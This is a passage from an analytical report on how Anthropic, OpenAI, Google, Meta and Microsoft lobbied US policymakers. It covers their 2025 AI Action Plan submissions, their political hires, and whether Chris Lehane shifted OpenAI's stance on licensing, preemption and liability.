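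Anthropic opposed the moratorium throughout the search and later supported California's SB 53. Its positions didn't change with the search. We would expect this if the company wanted a Republican for access and never meant to ask for anything different. But Anthropic may also have backed out because the candidate would have argued for a softer line, in which case it was choosing staff to suit its position. The reporting doesn't include its reason for backing out.

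The quarrel became public that October, when Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into accepting rules that would hold back its competitors. A few days later he added that the company's government affairs strategy had been to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, answered on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He quoted Vice President Vance with approval and listed the ways the company was already working with the administration, including a $200 million defense agreement and its public praise for the AI Action Plan. As part of his defense, he wrote that every major AI company, including Anthropic, had hired policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations.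 Anthropic had also set up an advisory council that included senior former Trump officials.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* summarized that last point as Anthropic having hired senior former Trump officials, which overstates it. When Amodei made the statement, the former Trump officials Anthropic could point to were on its advisory council, while several former Biden officials had been employees for months. Council members advise a company from outside. They don't write its comments to agencies or decide which bills it supports, and it can appoint them largely for show.

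In the statement, Amodei kept the positions that had caused the trouble. He said that Anthropic had long preferred a single federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, and had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them. The company supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He answered the argument that state laws would let China catch up by saying that the real danger was selling China American chips. He thus accepted the administration's goal and used it to defend a policy that Sacks disliked. Axios also concluded that Anthropic was doing damage control while keeping the positions it had always held.

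So Anthropic changed how it presented itself because of pressure from the government. The effort continued in December, when Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that the subjects included export controls and the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race. When the company announced its larger Washington team the following spring, a spokesperson said it would keep asking for chip export controls, a clear federal framework and model transparency. By then its federal affairs staff included registered lobbyists from both parties.

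The most prominent Republican hire of this period was Liddell, who joined the board on February 13, 2026. Besides the White House post, Liddell had been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company chose Liddell for experience in governance and technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). A board member ranks above the policy team and could in principle change the company's goals. But within weeks Anthropic's relationship with the government had become much worse. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in March, and Anthropic sued. Liddell's appointment did not bring the company round to the administration's view on the question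 that mattered most to the administration that spring.

Things improved for a while in April, when Clark said Anthropic was in talks with officials about its new Mythos model. The Daily Beast suggested that hiring Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, might have helped. The company was also paying Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump, and in May it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. These steps may have helped Anthropic get a hearing, but none of them required it to ask for different laws.

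Anthropic did give way to the government that summer. The administration put export controls on the company's most advanced models and lifted them about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. The controls had stopped Anthropic from selling its best products, which is enough to explain why it agreed, whether or not a new hire recommended it.

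In August, Anthropic put Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in charge of its relations with governments, though after a year like that one might have expected it to choose a Republican. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice who had worked in the Obama White House. The conservative policy expert Oren Cass, a friend, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions, so Anthropic may have considered Republican opinion even here. But as with Heck's promotion, the company filled a senior job with an alumnus of a Democratic administration over the more obvious political choice.

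Cuéllar's appointment is easier to explain by agreement on policy. He had co-led a 2025 study that helped shape SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed that bill almost a year before it hired him, so its position on state legislation, at least, came first. He had also sat since January on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, so the company's leaders knew his views well. After only four months, it is hard to judge whether he has changed anything, and he could already have influenced the company from the trust.

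Anthropic is already hiring to prepare for the next change of government. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, describes a program to brief candidates from both parties before the 2028 election. Staff with contacts in each party are a sensible precaution for a company that intends to keep the same message whoever wins.

OpenAI's hires in September 2026 matched regional politics even more closely. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) describes three people hired to work on state policy. Jessica Schumer, who served in the Obama administration and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, covers the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who has spent more than twenty years in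 cybersecurity and public policy, handles cyber defense in the states.

OpenAI had settled on its approach to the states before any of the new staff arrived. Under Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, it was already trying to get large states to pass similar laws that would amount to a national standard, and OpenAI (2026) had published its general policy agenda on June 3. Three months is too short to rule out that the new staff will change the plan. But OpenAI has sent a Democrat to deal with New York and a Republican to deal with Georgia, presumably because it wants much the same thing from both states and chose the person each is most likely to listen to.

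## What did the companies ask for in the 2025 AI Action Plan?

On February 6, 2025, the White House's science office asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, with a deadline of March 15. Each company could submit one response of up to 15 pages (Federal Register, 2025). NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, has posted 10,068 of them. The labs replied within about a week of each other, so a change of government can't explain why their answers differ.

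The White House wanted a plan that would sustain America's "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so a company that asked for less regulation was responding within the White House's own framing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2025) sent its response on March 13 under the name of Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. It first proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government, which the Commerce Department would oversee, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute (the department's office for testing advanced models). Companies that joined would keep the government informed about their models' capabilities and risks. In return, they would get intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules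 on the security of frontier models.

OpenAI gave SB 1047, which it had opposed in 2024, as an example of such a rule. It was vague about how much other state law it wanted to displace. At one point it offered companies relief from all 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year, but its detailed proposal covered only frontier model security. Many of the bills covered other issues, such as transparency and bias in companies' use of AI, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Under either reading, no binding federal duties would have replaced the state ones.

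On exports, OpenAI wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the top one. The middle tier, where the Biden administration had put most of the world, would hold only countries with a history of letting restricted chips reach China and its allies. OpenAI also wanted to end limits on how much computing power a country could buy. It called the whole world except China and a few Chinese allies a "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for all potential customers.

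The third large request was for the government to protect OpenAI's right to train models on copyrighted work under fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of such work without permission. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that paying for data would make America lose the race immediately.

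Lehane described the proposals in his introduction as coming from OpenAI's earlier *Economic Blueprint*, with an update on copyright. So OpenAI had settled on most of these positions before March 13, the date of the document.

Anthropic (2025) had sent its ten-page submission a week earlier, on March 6. It predicted that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It wanted the government to be able to test any such system, foreign or American, for uses such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. To that end, it asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests with the labs, give the testers secure computing facilities, and hire people who understood both AI and security.

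Anthropic was the only lab to write that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It was asking first for the means to gather that evidence and only later for a possible rule. It also offered some evidence of its own, reporting that its newest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the person asking was openly malicious.

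Anthropic made more specific requests about chips than OpenAI did. It asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia was selling to China within the existing export limits. The H20 is weaker than the H100 at the first stage of training, but very good at generating text. Generating text had become important because labs were increasingly improving their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

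Anthropic also wanted tighter rules for the middle tier of countries, which OpenAI wanted to shrink. Buyers there could order up to about 1,700 H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review, and those orders did not count towards their country's limit. Thirty buyers ordering just under that threshold could therefore bring in about 50,000 chips, as many as the country's limit allowed. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold but left the number to the officials who review exports. It also asked for more enforcement funding.

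The two labs' positions on China were closer than these requests suggest. OpenAI wrote that the controls "could" expand to chips for large-scale inference (running a trained model) and for reinforcement learning. That description fits the H20 fairly well, though OpenAI didn't name the chip or argue the point further.

Anthropic asked for nothing on preemption or copyright. Its silence on copyright is a little misleading, because it belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that also included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The coalition asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, and to resist state and federal legislation that would put "undue regulatory burdens" on developers. Anthropic may not have agreed with everything the coalition said, but the coalition's copyright request was much the same as OpenAI's.

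### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google sent its comments on the same day as OpenAI and made mostly similar requests. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) called for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, copyright rules that allow training on public material, and voluntary testing. Google complained that the Diffusion Rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies, including Google. It argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model, and it opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections.

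Among the labs, only Google proposed in its comments that a company's home government test the company's most capable models once and that other countries accept the result. This would help any company that sells the same model in dozens of countries.

Google's comments were unsigned, but Kent Walker, a lawyer, had been in charge of its global affairs since 2018. Two months earlier, Meta had replaced its policy chief, Nick Clegg, with Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's White House who had worked on policy at the company since 2011. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president since 2015, made the company's case in his Senate testimony that May, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

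Meta gave its submission to Platformer, which reported that most of it defended open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta warned that export controls on these models would let Chinese companies set the standard the world builds on. It also wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* adds that Meta warned about the cost of differing state rules.

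Accounts of Microsoft's submission disagree on whether it asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Axios (2025) saw a summary and reported requests on energy permits, training data, fraud and support for federal standards work, but nothing on state laws. PYMNTS doesn't mention such a request from Microsoft either. Fisher Phillips lists Microsoft among the companies pushing for preemption, but the firm's list of links to submissions doesn't include Microsoft's. These accounts leave Microsoft's position uncertain.

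| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy leader in March 2025 | Chris Lehane, who joined in 2024 | Jack Clark, a founder | Kent Walker, since 2018 | Joel Kaplan, since January 2025 | Brad Smith, president since 2015 |
| State AI laws | Override those on frontier model security | No request | Override those affecting frontier models | Warned of the cost of differing rules | Accounts disagree |
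| Testing of models | Voluntary | Required if evidence of critical risk appears | Voluntary | Not in press accounts | Support for federal standards work |
| Diffusion Rule | More countries in the top tier | Fewer chips without review in the middle tier | Lighter burden on cloud companies | Not in press accounts | Not in press accounts |
| Chips for China | Keep controls, perhaps extend them | Restrict the H20 | No specific request | Not in press accounts | Not in press accounts |
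| Exports of model weights | Light controls, if any | Restrict certain weights | No specific request | No controls on open models | Not in press accounts |
| Copyright | Protect fair use | No request of its own | Protect fair use | Declare fair use by executive order | More access to publicly funded data |

### What the companies shared

The table leaves out energy and government use of AI because the companies largely agreed on them. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. OpenAI asked for special economic zones with faster permits, and Google and Microsoft also asked for quicker approvals and a better grid.

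All the companies also wanted the government to use more AI. OpenAI complained that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. Anthropic suggested that the administration find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. The companies' interest in selling AI largely explains these requests.

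Their language was also similar. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump and presented nearly every proposal as a kind of freedom. Google quoted Vice President Vance and looked forward to a "golden era of opportunity". Anthropic praised the administration's work on energy and hoped for American "dominance". Platformer noted that Anthropic presented AI risks as matters of national security, a subject the new administration cared about.

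Staffing is a poor explanation for any of this. Lehane came from political campaigns, Clark was a journalist before helping to found Anthropic, Walker is a lawyer, and Kaplan is a Republican and former official. Despite these different careers, they all started talking about dominance, most likely because they were writing to the same White House. Staff may have mattered in the limited sense that any competent policy team knows to quote the president to his own officials.

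Companies other than the labs took similar positions. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) compared submissions from different groups and found that the private sector broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though it called the sector "far from monolithic".

### Could staffing explain the differences?

Google offers the best check on whether OpenAI's request for preemption came from Lehane, who was fairly new there. In the same week as OpenAI, Google asked for preemption of state frontier laws, voluntary testing, lighter export rules and fair use. Its policy leadership had been stable for years, so a company evidently didn't need a new policy chief to want these things.

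IBM also asked for preemption, as did Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase, which don't train frontier models and were more worried about rules on using AI. The trade group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Because so many companies asked for preemption, Anthropic's silence on it needs explaining.

A new hire doesn't obviously explain that either, since Clark had been at Anthropic from the start. To support its most unusual request, required testing, the company cited *The case for targeted regulation*, an essay it had published in October 2024, before its hires from the Biden administration. The influence of former officials is more likely to show in its detailed requests on chips, which depend on knowing how the export rules work.

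The Google comparison shows that a company can reach OpenAI's positions without OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't show how OpenAI reached them. Lehane could still have moved OpenAI from some other position to the one Google already held, and only OpenAI's earlier statements can rule that out.

OpenAI argued for preemption on the grounds that state laws would help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Google argued instead that a patchwork of state laws would slow development and that frontier models should be a federal matter. OpenAI mentioned China or its Communist Party on 11 of its 15 pages, Anthropic on 3 of 10, and Google on 1 of 12, in a passage about patents.

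The more modest claim, that staff change how a company argues, could still be true. Meta also cited China to defend open models, so the two companies that seem to have used the China argument most, OpenAI and Meta, were the two with the newest policy chiefs. But with only four companies, that would happen by chance one time in six. Another possible explanation is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January as a free download, competed directly with OpenAI's products and Meta's open models. Platformer points out that both companies used DeepSeek to justify policies they had already been lobbying for.

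Some of the differences also follow the companies' products closely. Meta gave away its models' weights and opposed controls on them, while Anthropic kept its weights secret and wanted the government to restrict exports of certain weights. Meta probably would not have asked for limits on its own main product even if someone from Anthropic's policy team had replaced Kaplan.

### The requests and the final plan

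The administration published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's message is that regulation must not stifle innovation, and its sections cover permits for data centers, wider use of AI, exports to allies and tighter export controls. The companies got some of what they wanted, either from the plan or from separate decisions that year.

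| Request | Who made it | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centers and power | Nearly everyone | Included it in the plan |
| Preemption of state frontier laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds |
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Left copyright out of the plan |
| Freedom to release open models | Meta | Encouraged open models in the plan |
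| Government testing, required if risks prove critical | Anthropic | Kept a federal testing center, without requiring tests |
| A revised Diffusion Rule | OpenAI, Anthropic | Withdrew the rule in May |
| Restrictions on the H20 | Anthropic | Required licenses in April, then allowed sales in August |

The match on permits in the first row is almost no evidence that the companies influenced the plan. In January, before any of them wrote in, Trump had ordered a plan to remove burdens on AI companies, and he had already promised more energy. The companies knew this and chose their requests accordingly. The plan would probably have said much the same about permits if none of the labs had replied.

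The support for open models is more interesting because it was less predictable. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called it unexpected, since some officials worried that China was benefiting from American openness. To use invented figures, suppose the plan had a 60% chance of backing open models if Meta's lobbying was effective and a 30% chance if it was not. An observer who began with even odds would then be two-thirds confident that the lobbying had worked.

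Even then it would be hard to give Meta the credit. IBM, the French lab Mistral and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, all argued for open models too. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, a Commerce Department agency under Biden had already published a fairly positive report on open models. Some of the plan's stated reasons for supporting them also have little to do with Meta, such as their use in academic research and by businesses that can't send sensitive data to an outside company.

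The White House's rules make borrowing hard to trace. Every submission had to carry a statement that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution", so officials could have copied a paragraph from OpenAI without saying so. One passage in the plan resembles OpenAI's suggestion to check foreign models for back doors and malign influence. In it, the administration told its testing center to look for both in adversaries' AI systems, but national security officials commonly use those phrases. The companies' more distinctive ideas, such as Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target and OpenAI's proposed National Transmission Highway Act, are missing from the plan.

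Companies may have most of their influence outside written comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which studied the evidence cited in public comments on AI, found that businesses cited less evidence than any other group except individuals whose comments contained little information. Businesses mostly cited websites. This is evidence against the idea that companies win over regulators by overwhelming them with research, at least in public comments. The study doesn't cover private conversations, and Lehane was at the White House the week before OpenAI's submission.

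Critics of the plan thought those private contacts mattered more. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Tech Policy Press that the administration had brought tech companies into the heart of the White House from its first day. A coalition statement published by the AI Now Institute described the plan as "written by Big Tech interests", though the statement came out days before the plan did. But the plan left out the copyright protection that OpenAI, Google, Meta and their shared coalition had all asked for.

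Praise for the plan is no better as evidence. Kaplan called it "incredibly important" the day after Trump presented it, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Anthropic also praised it, even though the administration had already announced that it would let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China.

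## Did OpenAI's arguments change when Chris Lehane took over its policy team?

Google's submission asked for federal preemption even though the company had no new policy chief. Whether Lehane changed what OpenAI asked for depends on its earlier positions, which had varied a good deal. Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI lobbied against strict European rules, proposed that the federal government license the most powerful models, and then opposed California's attempt to regulate them. Lehane joined during this period and took charge of policy only at the end of August 2024.

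### What OpenAI wanted under Anna Makanju

Lehane's predecessor was Anna Makanju, a lawyer who had spent eight years in the Obama administration. She advised Vice President Biden and held national security jobs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*. She then worked on technology regulation at Facebook. By August 2024 she had been OpenAI's vice president of global affairs for three years, TechStory reported, so she was in charge for most of the period examined here. Both Makanju and Lehane had worked for Democratic White Houses, but she was a foreign policy official and he was a campaign operative.

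In 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which sets strict requirements for systems it classes as "high-risk". That June, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials at a meeting in Brussels that they were worried general-purpose models would fall into that class. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. A Commission source complained that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like.

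OpenAI answered in September with a seven-page white paper, which said that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Under one draft, a company could avoid the strict requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to think someone might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting companies that banned high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

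The company also wanted to make its models safer without a new official assessment each time. It opposed an amendment that would have classed a model as high-risk for producing text that readers could mistake for a person's. The European Parliament left that amendment out of the version it approved in June 2023.

Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models. In October 2022 the US government warned that putting the Act's risk-management duties on all providers of such models would be "very burdensome" and in some cases impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Under Makanju, then, OpenAI was already asking for lighter regulation of its products, and a Democratic administration was making much the same case.

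On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses, as described in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Makanju sat behind him at the hearing, according to Lapowsky's profile of Lehane in the AI publication Transformer, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

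Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, also called for companies to test powerful models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. In June, OpenAI repeated its support for licensing in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted to a Commerce Department agency. The comment also supported registration and suggested that licensing the firms that supply computing power could help with enforcement. Ten days later, Altman (2023) restated this position to senators in writing in *Questions for the Record*.

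A company could sincerely hold the positions in both the licensing proposal and the European white paper, though they look like opposites. OpenAI wanted licenses for future models likely to be more capable than any already shown to be safe, which probably left out everything it was selling at the time. The European amendments would have covered GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, which were already on the market. But Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety measures, then refused when anyone tried to make those measures a legal minimum.

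By the following spring, OpenAI had stopped mentioning licenses, at least to the Commerce Department. On March 27, 2024, it sent comments on open models to the same agency it had told about licensing nine months earlier (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI wrote that developers of the most expensive models should test them for catastrophic risks and add any necessary protections before release, but it also praised the "voluntary" approach of the government's AI Safety Institute.

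The agency had asked a narrower question this time, so OpenAI's silence on licensing doesn't prove that it had given up on the idea. Still, the omission was odd, because the government wanted to know what to do about powerful models that nobody can withdraw after release, and requiring a license to build them is one of the more obvious answers.

### Lehane's route into the company

Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House, been press secretary for Al Gore's 2000 campaign, and run policy and communications at Airbnb. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*, that he got to know Altman slightly while at Airbnb and contacted him with advice after ChatGPT took off in late 2022.

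It isn't clear exactly when Lehane's advice became paid work. On March 18, 2024, Kachwala's *Political veteran Chris Lehane nearing deal to join OpenAI* cited a report that he had been consulting for Altman for more than a year, including during the board crisis of November 2023. About five weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* said he had been consulting for around a year. On either account, he had probably started by the May 2023 Senate hearing.

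By April 25, 2024, Lehane was OpenAI's vice president of public works. He described the job to Axios as explaining AI's effects to people beyond elected officials, in fields such as education and health care, while Makanju still dealt with policymakers. On August 30, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had named him vice president of global policy, according to Tanna's *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy*. Makanju became vice president of global impact. OpenAI called the change a reorganization for a growing company, but a former employee told Lapowsky that Makanju had not wanted the move and that her new role was less prominent. Lehane still led OpenAI's policy work in September 2026, according to Curi.

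| Date | Lehane's role | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | None | Asked the EU not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk |
| May and June 2023 | Probably a consultant | Proposed licenses for future powerful models |
| March 27, 2024 | Consultant, negotiating a job | Praised a voluntary approach to safety testing |
| August 21, 2024 | Vice president of public works | Opposed SB 1047 |
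| January 13, 2025 | Head of global policy | Asked for federal preemption in its *Economic Blueprint* |
| March 13, 2025 | Head of global policy | Asked for liability protection for companies that cooperate voluntarily |

If the reported dates are right, Lehane was advising Altman both when OpenAI proposed licensing and when it stopped talking about it, so his presence alone can't explain the change. As a consultant, he may have had little to do with policy, or he may have thought the licensing proposal was good politics in 2023. As late as October 2024, he told Albergotti that Altman had revealed his character by being willing to call for regulation.

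### The letter against SB 1047

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. OpenAI (2024) endorsed the goal of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them.

Kwon's main reason was national security. The bill dealt with dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and he argued that the federal government had the experts and intelligence agencies to handle them. He said that if states hired from the same small pool of experts, everyone would have fewer. He argued that federal policies would serve the country better than "a patchwork of state laws" and help it keep its advantage over countries like China. He also warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

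The argument's weak point was that there was little federal regulation to defer to. Kwon cited Biden's executive order, voluntary commitments by the companies, international declarations and several bills that Congress had not passed. None of these gave officials the power to sue over a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have.

This letter contains most of the case that OpenAI made to the Trump administration seven months later. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took on the policy role. It had, but only nine days before. By then he had been a vice president for about four months and had been advising Altman for more than a year. He may also have started doing the job before it was announced.

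On the other hand, Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, so OpenAI had been dealing with the bill since at least early summer, when Makanju was in charge of relations with policymakers. She, Kwon or Altman could have settled the company's position without Lehane and then put him in charge of arguing for it.

The letter is therefore very weak evidence about his influence, since we would expect such a letter whether or not he had persuaded his colleagues to oppose the bill.

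Altman had used some of the same ideas in his 2023 testimony. He spoke of keeping America's lead in AI and developing the technology with democratic values, and he mentioned national security as a reason to test models. He presented these ideas alongside a request for federal licenses, but in 2024 Kwon used them to argue against state regulation.

### Changes in position by March 2025

In the submission to the White House that Lehane signed (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's main request was similar to the one in Kwon's letter, but what it offered in return was different.

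| | Letter to Wiener, August 2024 | Submission to the White House, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should oversee frontier models | The federal government | The federal government |
| Form of federal oversight | "Federal regulation", without details | A voluntary partnership |
| Liability | No request | Protection for companies that take part |
| What states should do | Make laws on hiring bias and deepfakes, and help build data centers | Help build infrastructure and train workers |
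| AI Safety Institute | Congress should back it | The government could redesign it |
| Presidential policy | Praise for Biden's executive order | Quotation from Trump's executive order |
| Harm from state laws | Slower innovation, and talent leaving California | Slower innovation, and an advantage for China |

The voluntary terms are a smaller change than they seem, because OpenAI had been moving towards them for about a year before Lehane made them explicit. In 2024, Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported federal regulation, but he didn't name any binding duty it would accept. Most of the federal measures he praised were voluntary or offered money and research support. The company also praised voluntary testing in March 2024.

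The role OpenAI proposed for the states changed more. Kwon had said that OpenAI was ready to work with state legislators on issues such as deepfakes. In its March submission, OpenAI suggested many things for states to build but named no particular subject for them to regulate, although its formal request for preemption covered only the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not have granted the request alone.

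The contrast with 2023 is sharpest on liability. Altman told a senator that year that AI companies, the businesses building on their services and users should each be responsible for the choices they controlled. He warned that very strict rules could push companies into censoring their models, but also that if the rules were too lax, a company could benefit from weak oversight "at the expense of the overall good of society". In 2025 OpenAI asked only for relief. Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive for sharing models with the federal government should be that companies "don't have to go through the state stuff".

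These two statements don't directly contradict each other. Altman was describing a general framework for harm caused by AI, and Lehane wanted to exempt companies from one group of state laws if they cooperated with federal testers. But a company that still worried about lax liability rules would probably have said what should replace the state rules.

Of OpenAI's main changes in position, the request for liability protection is the most likely to be due to Lehane. The company had stopped pressing for licenses in its comments to the Commerce Department before he became an employee, and it had argued for federal rather than state oversight before he ran the policy team. It asked for liability protection after he took over, and he defended the idea in interviews.

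But by then, OpenAI had seen from SB 1047 what a state liability law for frontier models might look like, which Altman had no reason to consider in 2023. The country had also elected a president hostile to regulation, so the request had a better chance. Google had asked for limits on developers' responsibility too, so a different head of policy at OpenAI could easily have made the same request.

### From licensed industry to public infrastructure

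OpenAI's comparisons for AI changed more clearly than its policy requests. In 2023, it defended licensing in its comments to the Commerce Department by pointing to other industries that need licenses, including air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, all of which can hurt many people if something goes wrong.

In his first interview as an OpenAI executive, in April 2024, Lehane compared AI to the New Deal. He told Axios that the public works of the 1930s helped make America the "arsenal of democracy" and spread the benefits of industry to ordinary people, and that AI could do the same if the country treated it as critical infrastructure. He said people should therefore want OpenAI to succeed, because democratic societies would succeed with it.

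Lehane kept adding historical comparisons. In October he told Albergotti that democratic countries could build a shared AI system much as they had built a financial system around the dollar at Bretton Woods in 1944. He also brought up Eisenhower's highways and the 1996 telecommunications law, which passed while he worked in the Clinton White House. In its *Economic Blueprint*, published in January 2025, OpenAI wanted the government to clear the way for AI as it had for the early car industry, by preempting a "state-by-state tangle" of roads and rules (quoted in Mealey's *OpenAI Lays Down ‘Rules Of The Road’ For Regulation, Development*). On the day of publication, Lehane told Axios that AI was "like electricity" (*OpenAI's new "blueprint"*, 2025).

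In 2023 OpenAI used the power industry as an example of a dangerous business that needs a license, but by 2025 it was using electricity as an example of something the government should help build. The second comparison makes regulation look like an obstacle and suits a company that wants public help with power lines and data centers.

Lehane probably influenced OpenAI's choice of historical comparisons. They became prominent when he arrived, he used them repeatedly under his own name, and some came from his own career. In August 2024, Kwon had instead used the telephone and the internet to make a legal point about which level of government regulates new technologies. If OpenAI had promoted someone else, it would probably still have wanted more electricity, but it might never have invoked the New Deal.

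Some of the new policy ideas may be his as well. In the October interview, Lehane proposed special economic zones where AI companies could get energy faster, and a national policy on transmission lines. Both became formal requests in the March 2025 submission. He proposed them six days before the presidential election, so OpenAI did not invent them to please Trump. However, he was already speaking for the company, and colleagues may have come up with them. He also estimated that the country would need 50 gigawatts for AI by 2030, and any lab that believed this would have asked for help with energy.

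OpenAI may also have chosen its infrastructure message before it chose Lehane. Axios called him the "new face" of that message and wrote that the company was partly responding to the public's growing distrust of Silicon Valley. OpenAI gave him the title of vice president of public works, which suggests it already had some of the message in mind when it hired him.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, thought the election was the main cause. In *Star Spangled AI*, the group interpreted the *Economic Blueprint* as a pivot after Trump's victory, with OpenAI rejecting government oversight and borrowing "the language of the right". The group had a point about the language. Lehane told Axios in March 2025 that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". He thought the biggest risk might now be missing out on AI's benefits.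 Kwon had called Biden's order on AI a "landmark", but OpenAI left it out of its proposals to the White House after Trump revoked it.

But ARI went too far in saying that OpenAI rejected oversight. *AI in America: OpenAI's Economic Blueprint* (2025) still asked the federal government to lead the development of national security tests. Several of the themes also predated Trump's victory. Kwon had argued against a patchwork of state laws in August, and Lehane was already describing a contest between "democratic AI" and "autocratic AI" in October. If Kamala Harris had won, OpenAI would presumably have kept praising Biden's order and still asked for federal rules instead of state ones.

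Kwon mentioned China once in his letter, whereas OpenAI mentioned it on most pages of the submission. Lehane's promotion, Trump's election and the release of DeepSeek's R1 could each explain the greater emphasis, but they all happened within about five months, so we can't use their dates to separate their effects.

### Did OpenAI's tactics become harsher?

Lapowsky interviewed 18 people for the profile, including former OpenAI employees, Lehane's former colleagues, legislators and other political and technology figures. Several greatly admired Lehane. The profile describes OpenAI becoming much more aggressive towards its opponents while he led its policy work.

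Under Makanju, OpenAI mostly tried to win policymakers over. A former Biden official called her a "straight shooter" who cared about AI safety, and a former Obama official said she wanted people to see OpenAI as constructive. Neither account is ideal for comparing her with Lehane, because the Biden official had never worked directly with him, and people who meet a company when it is asking for regulation will naturally find it pleasant to deal with.

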